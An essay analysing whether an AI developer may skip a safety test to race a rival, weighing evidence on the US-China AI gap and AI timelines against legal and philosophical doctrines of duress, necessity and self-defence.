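The probabilities in Lab A's sums were invented. Evidence exists for most of the real ones, and some are much better supported than others. The four assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find behind racing are not quite enough for Lab A. It also needs Rival B to be the one that gets ahead, and it needs the skipped test to make the difference. Leaving aside for a moment when AGI will arrive, its argument consists of five claims:

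1. Rival B is racing.
2. Rival B will get ahead.
3. Its lead will be decisive.
4. It will use the lead to do grave harm.
5. Racing now would prevent this.

All five have to be true. In public debate, Lab A is usually an American company and Rival B is China, so most of the evidence concerns the United States and China.

### Is China racing?

Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy and are not aiming for AGI. National programmes such as "AI Plus" push AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services. He also said that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

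Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and behaviour. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that governments invest relatively little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still move between labs and countries. Developers also publish the weights of many leading models, the numbers that let anyone run them. A government that expected the first AGI to rule the world would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models.

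A secret programme would not appear in policy documents, though, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence. Rival B could also take the lead without racing for domination, because Chinese companies compete hard for customers and one of them could get ahead for commercial reasons. So the evidence against a Chinese race makes a Chinese lead less likely but doesn't rule it out.

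### Who is ahead?

American developers are ahead, by less than a year on most measures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in spring 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute used 70 tests of narrow hacking skills to compare models with published weights against the best closed ones. *Import AI 465* reports that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier (Clark, 2026). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

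Other figures also suggest that China is catching up, which supports the racers' case. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at a record low of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 per cent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Analysts thought that Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot launched in July, could narrow the gap to weeks (Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026).

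Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the top US models, scoring 32.2 per cent against their average of 76.2 per cent in a joint British and American assessment (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI warned that its estimate of the model's hacking ability had a wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Small percentage gaps can mislead, because two models that both pass most of the tests get similar scores even if one is far better at the hardest tasks. Most of these comparisons also cover only released models, and companies keep stronger ones in-house, so the real gap could be wider or narrower.

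The middle of the British range fell from 8 months to 5.5 in roughly a year. On a crude projection, if the gap kept shrinking by 2.5 months a year, China would draw level in a little over two years and be two months ahead after three. China would then overtake within Lab A's three years, but a two-month lead falls far short of domination.

Overtaking a leader is also probably harder than catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so it is harder to advance the frontier than to reach it. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation, but once they catch up there is no longer a leader to learn from.

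Limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on China's AI developers. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips since 2022. Bloomberg's analysts say that American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms concentrate on efficiency and may give up some performance (ChinaTechNews). The gap has narrowed despite the restrictions, so they evidently slow China without stopping it. Rendall and colleagues note that the American government has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This suggests that officials are not sure a Chinese lead would be decisive.

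### How soon AI could be powerful enough

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

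Their main evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's internal models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, though the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

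Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which puts the speed-up five months ahead of their 2027 scenario. They also extended several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and most of these simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

The group's forecasts have moved a lot within one year:

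- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75 per cent.
- In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)).
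- In August, the group's dates hardly changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up they now think is happening.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR's index consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable results, so it could rise quickly while AI remained weaker at deciding what to research. However, much of the work of improving AI has checkable results, and the rejected papers reflect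 what agents could do at one point, while agents keep improving.

If the forecasters are right, powerful AI is near in the ordinary sense, and nobody can dismiss Lab A's fear as a worry for the 2030s. But they forecast only when such AI will exist, and Lab A's fear is about who will have it. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, an American company. If AI research has begun to compound, the evidence for it comes from the country that is already ahead, which gives a Chinese developer more reason than an American one to fear a rival's decisive lead.

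Lifland and colleagues respond to their forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, rather than a race, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. They also think China could probably steal the method for training one, and maybe the model itself. Short timelines also make Lab A's test more important, since a model close to that level would be much more dangerous to release untested than today's models.

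### Would a lead be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first is enough to dominate other countries. If capability rose in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this view Rival B would need a long lead, and today's gaps are only months long. A lead of months could still be enough if AI systems were improving themselves so fast that each month added several levels.

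The United States had something close to such a lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it could not keep the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons now make it unlikely that one country could use AI to dominate another. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would have to destroy all its weapons in one strike or build a near-perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would mean finding every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, in an operation nobody could rehearse. A defence would have to stop decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, and smuggled bombs. Fearon notes that North Korea is quite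 secure against an American invasion, despite having a tiny economy and 7 per cent of America's population. He concludes that a decisive AI weapon is not likely enough to justify intensive arms racing.

Fearon's argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. He accepts that the first country to use advanced AI in battle might seize territory, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting disables American forces early. He also makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds on a large scale, because nobody could do much about that. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

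A lead in AI would also take time to turn into power. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. The same delay applies to military power. As Fearon points out, an AI might produce a brilliant design for drone swarms, but somebody would have to build the factories and train the forces to use them. Other countries could use that time to respond.

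Rival B could also lose its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 means withstanding the most determined attacks by powerful states. A competitor that can steal a model does not stay far behind for long. And if Rival B got its lead by letting AI improve itself very quickly, it would be more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no country would have a decisive lead. Haste would therefore be most dangerous, for Lab A as well as Rival B, when progress is fast enough that a lead could be decisive.

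### What would the winner do?

There is hardly any direct evidence about what Rival B would do with a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual fear that an authoritarian state would impose lasting world domination, abolish free elections and spread human rights abuses. The fear has some basis, since China's government already censors and monitors its own citizens, but how it would treat distant countries is much less clear.

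The evidence is better for the narrower claim that Chinese developers are less careful. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The same tests suggested that it might be better than other Chinese models with published weights at resisting hijacking and attempts to bypass its safeguards. But anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards.

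This harm doesn't depend on China being ahead. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best American models in the British hacking tests, but it could still help someone who wanted to make a biological weapon, and skipping Lab A's test would not reduce that risk.

Lab A also has to compare Rival B with whoever would win instead. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. In the earlier calculations, Rival B had a 0.5 chance of using a decisive lead disastrously. If Lab A's own side had a 0.1 chance of doing the same, and won every lead that Rival B lost, the benefit of skipping the test would fall from 0.009 to 0.0072, while the added risk would still be 0.010.

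### Would racing now prevent it?

On current figures, running the full test would probably not put Lab A far behind Rival B. The American lead is roughly four to eight months, and the test takes six. If all of Lab A's other work stopped during the test, the company would end up somewhere between two months behind Rival B and two months ahead. That would be uncomfortable for Lab A, but Rival B would not have a decisive lead.

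Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing, argued in 2024 that the United States needed a healthy lead partly so that it could use some of that lead for safety (Rendall and colleagues). On that reasoning, making time for safety tests is one of the main purposes of a lead, so a developer that refuses to use any of its lead for a test can't rely on this argument.

The possibility of theft weakens the case further, because if Rival B can steal Lab A's model, it also gains the six months that Lab A saves. Better security and keeping advanced chips out of China would both protect the lead without adding a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe.

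Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, makes an argument for speed that does not depend on who wins. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states cannot tell what their rivals can do and may miscalculate, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, as he says some already do. Even if Kreps is right, her argument depends on openness, so it offers little support to a lab that quietly drops a test.

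Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their payoff table to reflect doubts like these. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their numbers, racing still never does worse than holding back. It does equally well if the other side holds back, and better if the other side races, because holding back then gets 0. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that restraint makes the other side less likely to race.

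### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have feared before that a rival would be first to build a decisive weapon. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Some scientists who ran the American bomb programme later thought that Germany might be a year ahead.

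The German army decided in early 1942 that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the German programme stayed small. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat soon left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because he thought the reason for it had gone. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

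After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans wrongly feared a "missile gap", in which it would soon have far more long-range missiles than they did. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 100 of them in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961 the agencies had photographs from spy satellites, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was probably about four. The United States was ahead, with several dozen missiles, but Kennedy's administration kept enlarging the American force.

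Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying about China to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The missile gap fits that description. The US Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and it operated many of the missiles that America built in response.

In both cases, officials reasoned from what the rival could do because they did not know what it had decided to do. Learning the truth took about five years for the German bomb and three for the missiles. Lab A thinks it has about three years, but it can learn some things faster, because anyone can test a Chinese model on the day its developer releases it. But anything Chinese labs keep private is as hard to see as the Soviet launchers were in 1958.

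Two cases are too few to show that feared leads usually turn out to be imaginary. Even if only half of all such fears were false, two picked at random would both be false a quarter of the time. People remember these two because the mistakes were so dramatic, so they aren't a random sample either.

Forecasters have also underestimated how close a rival was. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested one the following month.

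A fear can also look false afterwards because somebody acted on it. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the plant that supplied heavy water for the German nuclear programme's reactors. This probably made little difference, since the German army had already given up on building a bomb during the war. But if the army had still been pursuing one, the sabotage might have stopped it, and the fear of a German bomb might still look like a false alarm.

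## Imminence and pressure on the will

Many Americans who feared a German bomb or a missile gap were sincere but wrong. A false alarm badly weakens a claim to have done the right thing, but it may not weaken an excuse. If a robber points a gun at a cashier and it turns out to be empty, nobody blames the cashier for opening the safe. So Lab A could offer an excuse instead, arguing that nobody could fairly be expected to resist such a fear of Rival B.

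A plea of duress does not depend on whether the act was for the best. A man who helps a gang kill two strangers because it will otherwise kill him has not chosen the lesser evil, yet some people would forgive him. Imminence seems to matter here because someone with a knife at his throat has no time to think the matter over, as he would if the harm were three years away. Philosophers disagree about why that should make a difference.

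### Fear that overpowers choice

A common explanation for the imminence requirement is that terror takes away control. In *Hudson and Taylor*, the case of the two teenage witnesses, the judges wrote that threats can overbear a person's will so that the crime is "no longer the voluntary act of the accused". The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein, in *Duress* (1995), calls this the voluntarist view. On this view, a threat's nearness is evidence of panic, because a victim given more time is more likely to be in control of himself when he commits the crime.

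Finkelstein argues that imminence cannot matter only as evidence of panic. If it did, a defendant could meet the requirement by showing that a remote threat really had made him panic. Courts don't allow that, and she thinks they have good reason. A man who robs a bank because he is mad with fear for his new sports car should have no defence. The imminence rule is therefore partly a standard of firmness that frightened people have to meet.

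People under duress usually do not lose control of their actions. Someone who robs a bank on a gangster's orders may spend weeks planning the robbery, and the gangster relies on that person to reason well. Soldiers can train themselves to resist torture, but training does not prevent an epileptic seizure.

The legal scholar George Fletcher tried to defend the idea by calling such acts *morally* involuntary, even though the person chooses them. Whether an act counts as involuntary then depends partly on how the harm done compares with the harm avoided. In his example, nobody could plead that a threat to break his finger had compelled him to destroy the rest of the world. Finkelstein accepts that verdict, but she points out that it comes from comparing the harms, so we learn nothing from it about the person's will.

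Neither version helps Lab A much. People can't stay in a blind panic for three years, though they can worry that long. The rival's lead that Lab A fears would be far worse than a broken finger, but it may never happen. The only thing Lab A is certain to lose by running the test is six months.

Thomas Hobbes's explanation of the excuse depends on the order of events. A man facing immediate death reasons that if he refuses he dies now, and if he obeys the law may execute him later, so he gains time by obeying. Hobbes concludes that no legal penalty can deter him. Finkelstein replies that a state could always make the penalty worse by adding torture to the death penalty, and that one might argue for punishing such crimes more heavily because they are hard to deter. Whatever its merits, Hobbes's argument counts against Lab A, because a regulator could fine it or shut it down within months, long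 before Rival B had a decisive lead.

### The captain in the storm

Aristotle denied that people under this kind of pressure act involuntarily. In *The Will*, the third book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he considers people who throw a ship's cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws property away for its own sake, he says, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and the crew. He calls such acts mixed but more like voluntary ones, because the person wants to do them at the time and moves his own limbs. Later writers often give the decision to a captain, as the philosophers Brink and Nelkin do in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013).

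The captain may be terrified, but he is thinking clearly and makes the right choice, so he is a better model for necessity than for duress. Aristotle's other example is closer to duress. A tyrant holds someone's parents or children and will kill them unless that person does something disgraceful. Aristotle says that we sometimes pardon people who do wrong under pressure "too strong for human nature", though we don't praise them. But he thinks a person should refuse some acts even if the alternative is the most painful death. He finds it absurd that Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, claims that circumstances compelled him to kill his mother.

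The captain's defence depends on the storm being an immediate danger. If he were in harbour and a storm were likely in three years, throwing the cargo overboard would be unreasonable, since he could repair the ship, carry less or stay at home. He also sacrifices only goods, whereas Lab A would be risking the lives of people who never joined its venture.

Finkelstein builds her theory on Aristotle. She thinks we excuse people under duress because they act from dispositions that we want people to have, such as loyalty to their families and concern for their own survival. Imminence is one of the facts that make giving in understandable. But this excuse covers only people who act for personal reasons. A bystander who burns a field to stop a fire from reaching a town has no personal stake, so he must show that he acted for the greater good. She adds that people who act for the state may have to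 consider only the general welfare.

The public case for racing is impartial in the same way, so on Finkelstein's theory it needs a justification. An executive could answer that he also fears for his own children, who might grow up under a foreign tyranny. That reason is personal and honourable, but an AI catastrophe would threaten the same children, so his love for them does not clearly favour skipping the test.

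One difficulty for Finkelstein is that good dispositions also motivate acts that nobody excuses. A father who embezzles from a hospital to pay for his daughter's wedding acts out of love. He differs from the tyrant's victim mainly in that he had a decent alternative.

### A fair opportunity to refuse

Brink and Nelkin put this difference at the centre of their account. They hold that people deserve blame for a wrong only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. This requires the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and a situation that gives them a fair chance to use that ability. Insanity impairs the ability, while duress leaves it intact but takes away the chance to use it. The Canadian judges in *Perka* and *Ruzic* reasoned similarly when they asked whether the defendants had any realistic choice.

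Here, as on the proxy view, time matters because people can use it to find a way out, so it matters little when there is no way out to find. In Katz's example, a man will die some months from now unless he helps a bank robber. Suppose the robbery is a week away and the robber has already killed the last person who went to the police. The man has a week to think, but he can only conclude that he is trapped. He would have no excuse if duress excused only people who had lost control, but he has a strong one if it excuses people who had no fair opportunity to refuse, and that seems the better verdict.

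### People who live under a threat

Galoob and Sheley (2022), in *Reconceiving Coercion-Based Criminal Defenses*, describe a woman known as G.M., whose husband beat and raped her, locked her up for whole weekends, and waited outside her workplace so she could not slip away. When she fled to the Dominican Republic, he tracked her down and threatened to harm a close family friend unless she came back. He made her do sex work and buy crack cocaine for him. Police arrested her six times in 1997 and 1998, and she pleaded guilty to every charge.

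A plea of duress would probably have failed. It is unclear whether each crime followed a specific threat, and some courts hold that a harm is not immediate if the defendant could have stalled. Yet G.M. was at least as constrained as someone with a gun to her head. Galoob and Sheley think lawyers go wrong by looking for a threat and the pressure the victim feels in response. They argue that the other person's power to determine what the victim does is what matters, and that felt pressure is an imperfect sign of this power. In one of their imagined variations on the case, the husband no longer needs to threaten her. He remarks to nobody in particular that it would be nice to have some drugs that evening, and she goes out to get them.

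BWJP (2023), an American organisation that works on domestic violence and the law, says jurors may assume that a gap between a threat and the threatened harm gives the victim time to reach safety. But the victim may still be in danger during what looks to an outsider like a lull, as Judy Norman arguably was while her husband slept.

These cases show that someone can lack a fair opportunity to refuse without facing an immediate attack, but they do so because of particular features of the victim's situation. G.M. feared an identifiable man who had hurt her many times, so she did not have to guess whether he would do it again. He wanted particular things from her, and obeying him was the safest course open to her. He also watched her, which made it dangerous to seek help. The next beating could come on any day, so the danger was constant rather than distant.

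A duress defense may not require previous violence. Joseph Toscano, a New Jersey chiropractor, owed a gambling debt to a gangster, whose brother told Toscano to write a false injury report for an insurance claim. The brother reminded Toscano that he and his wife lived behind a dark entrance and said that they would "jump at shadows". The trial judge did not let Toscano argue duress, but the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 1977. The brother had not said when any harm would come, but he was a particular person demanding a particular crime.

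Lab A's situation has almost none of these features. Rival B has never harmed or threatened Lab A, or asked it for anything, and would presumably welcome Lab A spending six months on testing. Lab A can also ask its government for help at any time without fear of punishment. Even a law without a timing rule might not help Lab A. According to Australia's Attorney-General's Department, the country's federal criminal code doesn't restrict the kind of harm that can support duress, and the conditions it lists do not mention imminence. But those conditions do include a threat that someone will carry out "unless an offence is committed".

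The lack of a threatener does not settle the moral question, since Finkelstein, like Brink and Nelkin, thinks that natural dangers can also excuse people. A defender of Lab A could therefore compare competition to a storm at sea. But Lab A still has safer alternatives that it has not tried, while a captain in a bad enough storm can only lighten the ship.

### A company that plans for years

The American banana company Chiquita faced a real threat and a real demand for money, as the US Department of Justice's *Chiquita Brands International Pleads Guilty to Making Payments to a Designated Terrorist* (2007) describes. In 1997 Carlos Castaño, the leader of a violent Colombian paramilitary group called the AUC, met a senior executive of Chiquita's Colombian subsidiary. He implied that the company's staff and property could come to harm if it did not pay. Chiquita made over 100 payments, worth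 more than $1.7 million, over more than six years. Notes from a May 1997 management meeting, which the National Security Archive quotes, describe the payments as the "cost of doing business in Colombia".

In 2001 the US government listed the AUC as a terrorist organisation, which made the payments a federal crime. In February 2003 outside lawyers told Chiquita to stop paying. They warned that a duress defence "can wear out through repetition" and that the company had made a business decision to stay in harm's way. In April a director recommended that the board consider leaving Colombia. The board instead reported the payments to the Department of Justice, and the company kept making them until February 2004. It sold the subsidiary that June, pleaded guilty in 2007 and agreed to pay a $25 million fine. In a later civil case, *In re Chiquita Brands International, Inc* (2018), a federal judge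 in Florida rejected the company's duress defence without sending it to a jury.

A local manager who made the first payment out of fear for his workers would have had a decent excuse. By the hundredth payment, Chiquita had had years to sell the business, as it eventually did.

Planning matters because a planner can prepare for pressure. It does not rule out an excuse by itself, since someone may carefully plan a bank robbery under duress. But a company with a board, a budget and a three-year strategy can foresee that it will want to skip a safety test. Lab A could put the six months into its release schedule, test early versions of the model during training and raise money to cover the delay. If it does none of this and then can't afford the test, its own plan has produced the emergency.

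Brink and Nelkin suggest that a person's abilities may affect how much pressure it takes to excuse them, so the same peer pressure might excuse a teenager more than an adult. If so, it should take a great deal of pressure to excuse a company. Lab A has lawyers and safety staff, and no frightened person has to decide alone. Only the people in the company feel fear, and a board allows the calmer ones to overrule the others.

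The excuse is even harder to use for someone who has published essays on how fast to build AI, as Amodei has, because that person has had time to reflect. Fletcher argues that people may rely on a justification in advance but not on an excuse, which is another reason not to base a policy on an excuse.

### Frightened people inside the lab

The people at Lab A may still feel dread. Suppose news arrives of a breakthrough at Rival B, and a terrified engineer signs a form falsely stating that a safety check is complete. She has done wrong, but most people would blame her less than if she had signed it to get home early. Brink and Nelkin allow for excuses that come in degrees, and hers would be partial.

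The excuse would not cover the whole policy. In *Whelan*, the Irish case about the stolen coins, the judges refused to excuse anyone whose will had had a reasonable opportunity to reassert itself. Lab A's staff would have that opportunity every day, because they could withdraw the model and test it at any time before something went wrong. The excuse is also personal. Finkelstein notes that other people may not help with an act that is only excused, unless they share the excuse. One executive's dread would therefore not excuse the colleagues who calmly drew up the release plan.

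Leaders have a weaker claim than the engineer because they have more power to change the plan. They may also have created some of the fear. An executive who spends years telling staff and lawmakers that losing the race means ruin is partly responsible for the pressure he later cites as an excuse, rather like someone who joins a gang and is then threatened by it.

An employee might say that she had heard this message so often that she could no longer question it. *Excuse* describes similar pressure on American prisoners in the Korean War. Their captors used endless lectures and small requests that gradually grew, until almost all the prisoners collaborated in some way. Courts have generally refused to treat such persuasion as duress, because it usually involved no threat of physical harm. Lab A's employee is also free to resign, whereas the prisoners could not leave.

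Dread could be a stronger excuse for a less harmful act. For example, an employee who was terrified of Lab A's own model might break a confidentiality agreement to reveal that the company had skipped the test. Even if that was wrong, it would be much less serious, so her fear could more easily excuse it.

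## Aggression, preventive war and rivals who fear each other

Fear may partly excuse a terrified engineer, but Lab A's leaders want to justify racing, and the justification people accept most readily is self-defence. Self-defence normally requires an imminent attack. On the proxy view, imminence is only evidence that no alternative is left, so Lab A can hope to offer better evidence instead. Several writers think imminence also matters for reasons that evidence about alternatives cannot address.

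### Aggression and mere capacity

In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder. After about twenty days in a lifeboat with almost nothing to eat, they had killed and eaten the dying cabin boy, Richard Parker. In *Defending Imminence* (2004), the American legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan compares the case with an invented version in which Parker blames Dudley for their plight and lunges at him with a knife. In both versions Dudley expects to die unless Parker does, but he is clearly allowed to kill Parker only in the invented one, because there Parker attacks him. Ferzan concludes that self-defence is a right to respond to aggression, and that the defender's need merely limits how that right may be used.

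On this view, imminence marks the point at which a possible danger becomes an attack. Ferzan calls it the *actus reus* (the criminal act) of aggression. A hostile intention is not enough to count as aggression, because people abandon their plans and a new intention is hard to tell from a passing wish.

She tests the proxy view with the case of a man who is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend is hot-tempered and quicker with a gun, so the man reasonably expects to die on the day his friend finds out, and his only chance is to shoot first. If need were all that mattered, he would be justified in killing his friend today, before the friend is even angry. Rival B is in the friend's position. Even if Lab A's forecasts are right, Rival B has so far only built AI models, as Lab A has.

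Ferzan admits that the imminence rule is sometimes too strict. She thinks the injured hiker in the desert may shoot the poisoner, whose earlier sabotage, stated plan and ability to carry it out together amount to aggression. Robinson's kidnapped man may act on any morning, because the kidnapping is itself an ongoing attack. But if aggression can begin before the harm is imminent, imminence is a proxy on her view too, for aggression instead of necessity.

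Lab A can reply that it need not show aggression, since skipping a test uses no force against Rival B. That is true, but Lab A would then have to plead necessity and would lose the privileges of self-defence. Ferzan notes that a defender may kill any number of culpable attackers and owes them nothing, whereas someone who pleads necessity must count the victims and pay for the damage. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a shipowner sensibly kept his vessel tied to a dock during a storm, and the court still made him pay for the damage to the dock. Even at $1 million a life, an expected loss of a million lives comes to $1 trillion, a high price for six months.

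### When an institution could act instead

Onder Bakircioglu's *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law* (2009) gives a political reason for the imminence requirement. Citizens leave the use of force to the state, and they may use it themselves only when an attack comes too fast for the state to protect them. He sees a similar arrangement in the United Nations Charter, which bans force between states, gives the Security Council authority over its use, and lets a state defend itself when the council cannot protect it.

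Ferzan thinks theories of this kind are a more elaborate version of the proxy view, because private force is unnecessary whenever the police can help. In *Self-Defense and the State* (2008), she argues that if self-defence were simply whatever force the state leaves to its citizens, it would expand every time the state failed. Bernhard Goetz, who had been mugged before, shot four youths on the New York subway after one of them asked him for five dollars. Ferzan argues that even if the police had failed Goetz in the past, his claim still depends on whether he had reason to think that these four were about to rob or kill him.

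Her objection weakens one argument that Lab A might borrow from Bakircioglu. China and the United States can each veto action by the Security Council, so the council cannot restrain either of them, but that doesn't make a competitor an attacker.

Bakircioglu's view still accounts for who should decide, which a calculation of harms leaves out. Even if Lab A were right that skipping the test would lower the total risk, its executives would be the wrong people to decide this for everyone else while a government had three years to restrict chip exports, negotiate with Rival B's government or order a shorter test.

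### A separate defence for distant threats

For threats that are not imminent, Steinhoff turns to the German defence of justifying emergency, which has stricter terms than self-defence.

He illustrates them with two would-be murderers. Carl comes towards you shouting "Die, pig!" and draws a gun seven steps away. Dave has bought a gun, plans to kill you with it in two weeks, and has gone to bed. In each case, shooting the man is almost certain to save you. A milder measure, tasering Carl or locking Dave up until the authorities arrive, has a 90 per cent chance of saving you.

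You may shoot Carl, but Steinhoff thinks you must accept some extra danger to yourself for Dave's sake. An added risk of ten percentage points may be too much to ask, but two or five might not be. The harm you do to Dave must also be more closely in proportion to the harm you prevent. And if Dave woke to find you standing over him with a gun, he would be permitted to fight back, while Carl would not.

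Part of Steinhoff's reason is that distant threats often fade or leave time to call the police. A person facing Carl also has no time for fine calculations. As Steinhoff puts it, "a self-defense situation is not a mathematics workshop". Lab A has three years and many mathematicians on staff, so it can make such calculations. In the earlier example, skipping the test cut the chance of Rival B's lead by half a percentage point more than running a two-month test did. Someone who could always choose the most effective measure would skip the test. Under the emergency rules, Lab A would have to run the test and give up the extra half point.

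Those terms cover harm to the person who poses the threat. When the harm falls on innocent people, German law calls this an aggressive emergency and requires that the interest protected substantially outweigh the one sacrificed. A narrow gain in expected lives would not be enough, and it is doubtful whether any gain would be if the act were certain to kill. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, partly because the law treated the passengers as mere means of saving others.

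Lab A would answer that it only exposes bystanders to a risk, and that every society tolerates some risks, such as road traffic. That distinction is fair, but most people who bear the risks of traffic also benefit from the roads and can vote for the governments that set speed limits. Hardly any of the people Lab A endangers have a say in its release plans.

Another of Steinhoff's examples resembles Lab A's case. A villain will kill Albert unless Albert points a revolver at your head, with one of its ten chambers loaded, and pulls the trigger once. Steinhoff thinks you may kill Albert if nothing else will stop him, although Albert acts only to save his own life. Lab A imposes a one-in-a-hundred risk of death, but on everybody. It is less guilty than Albert in one way, because it isn't aiming at anyone, but the threat it faces is much less certain than the one Albert faces. If you may kill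 Albert, a government may surely stop Lab A with a regulation.

### What a rival must do before a state may strike

In December 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers still use this formula to decide when a state may strike first. *The Merits of the Case*, a book chapter on the dispute, quotes a historian's view that the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements.

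Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this literally and think a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others think the Charter left in place the older right from the *Caroline* dispute.

In *Through the Looking Glass* (2020), the US Army lawyer Thomas Oakley argues that most readers have misunderstood Webster, and that necessity is the real test, with the imminence of the attack only relevant evidence. This is the proxy view applied to states. Webster's wording gives Oakley some support, since "instant" describes the necessity, not the attack. One of Oakley's examples shows how loosely governments use the word "imminent". After an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, President Trump said Soleimani had been plotting "imminent and sinister attacks". Days later, the formal American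 letter to the United Nations relied instead on a series of earlier attacks.

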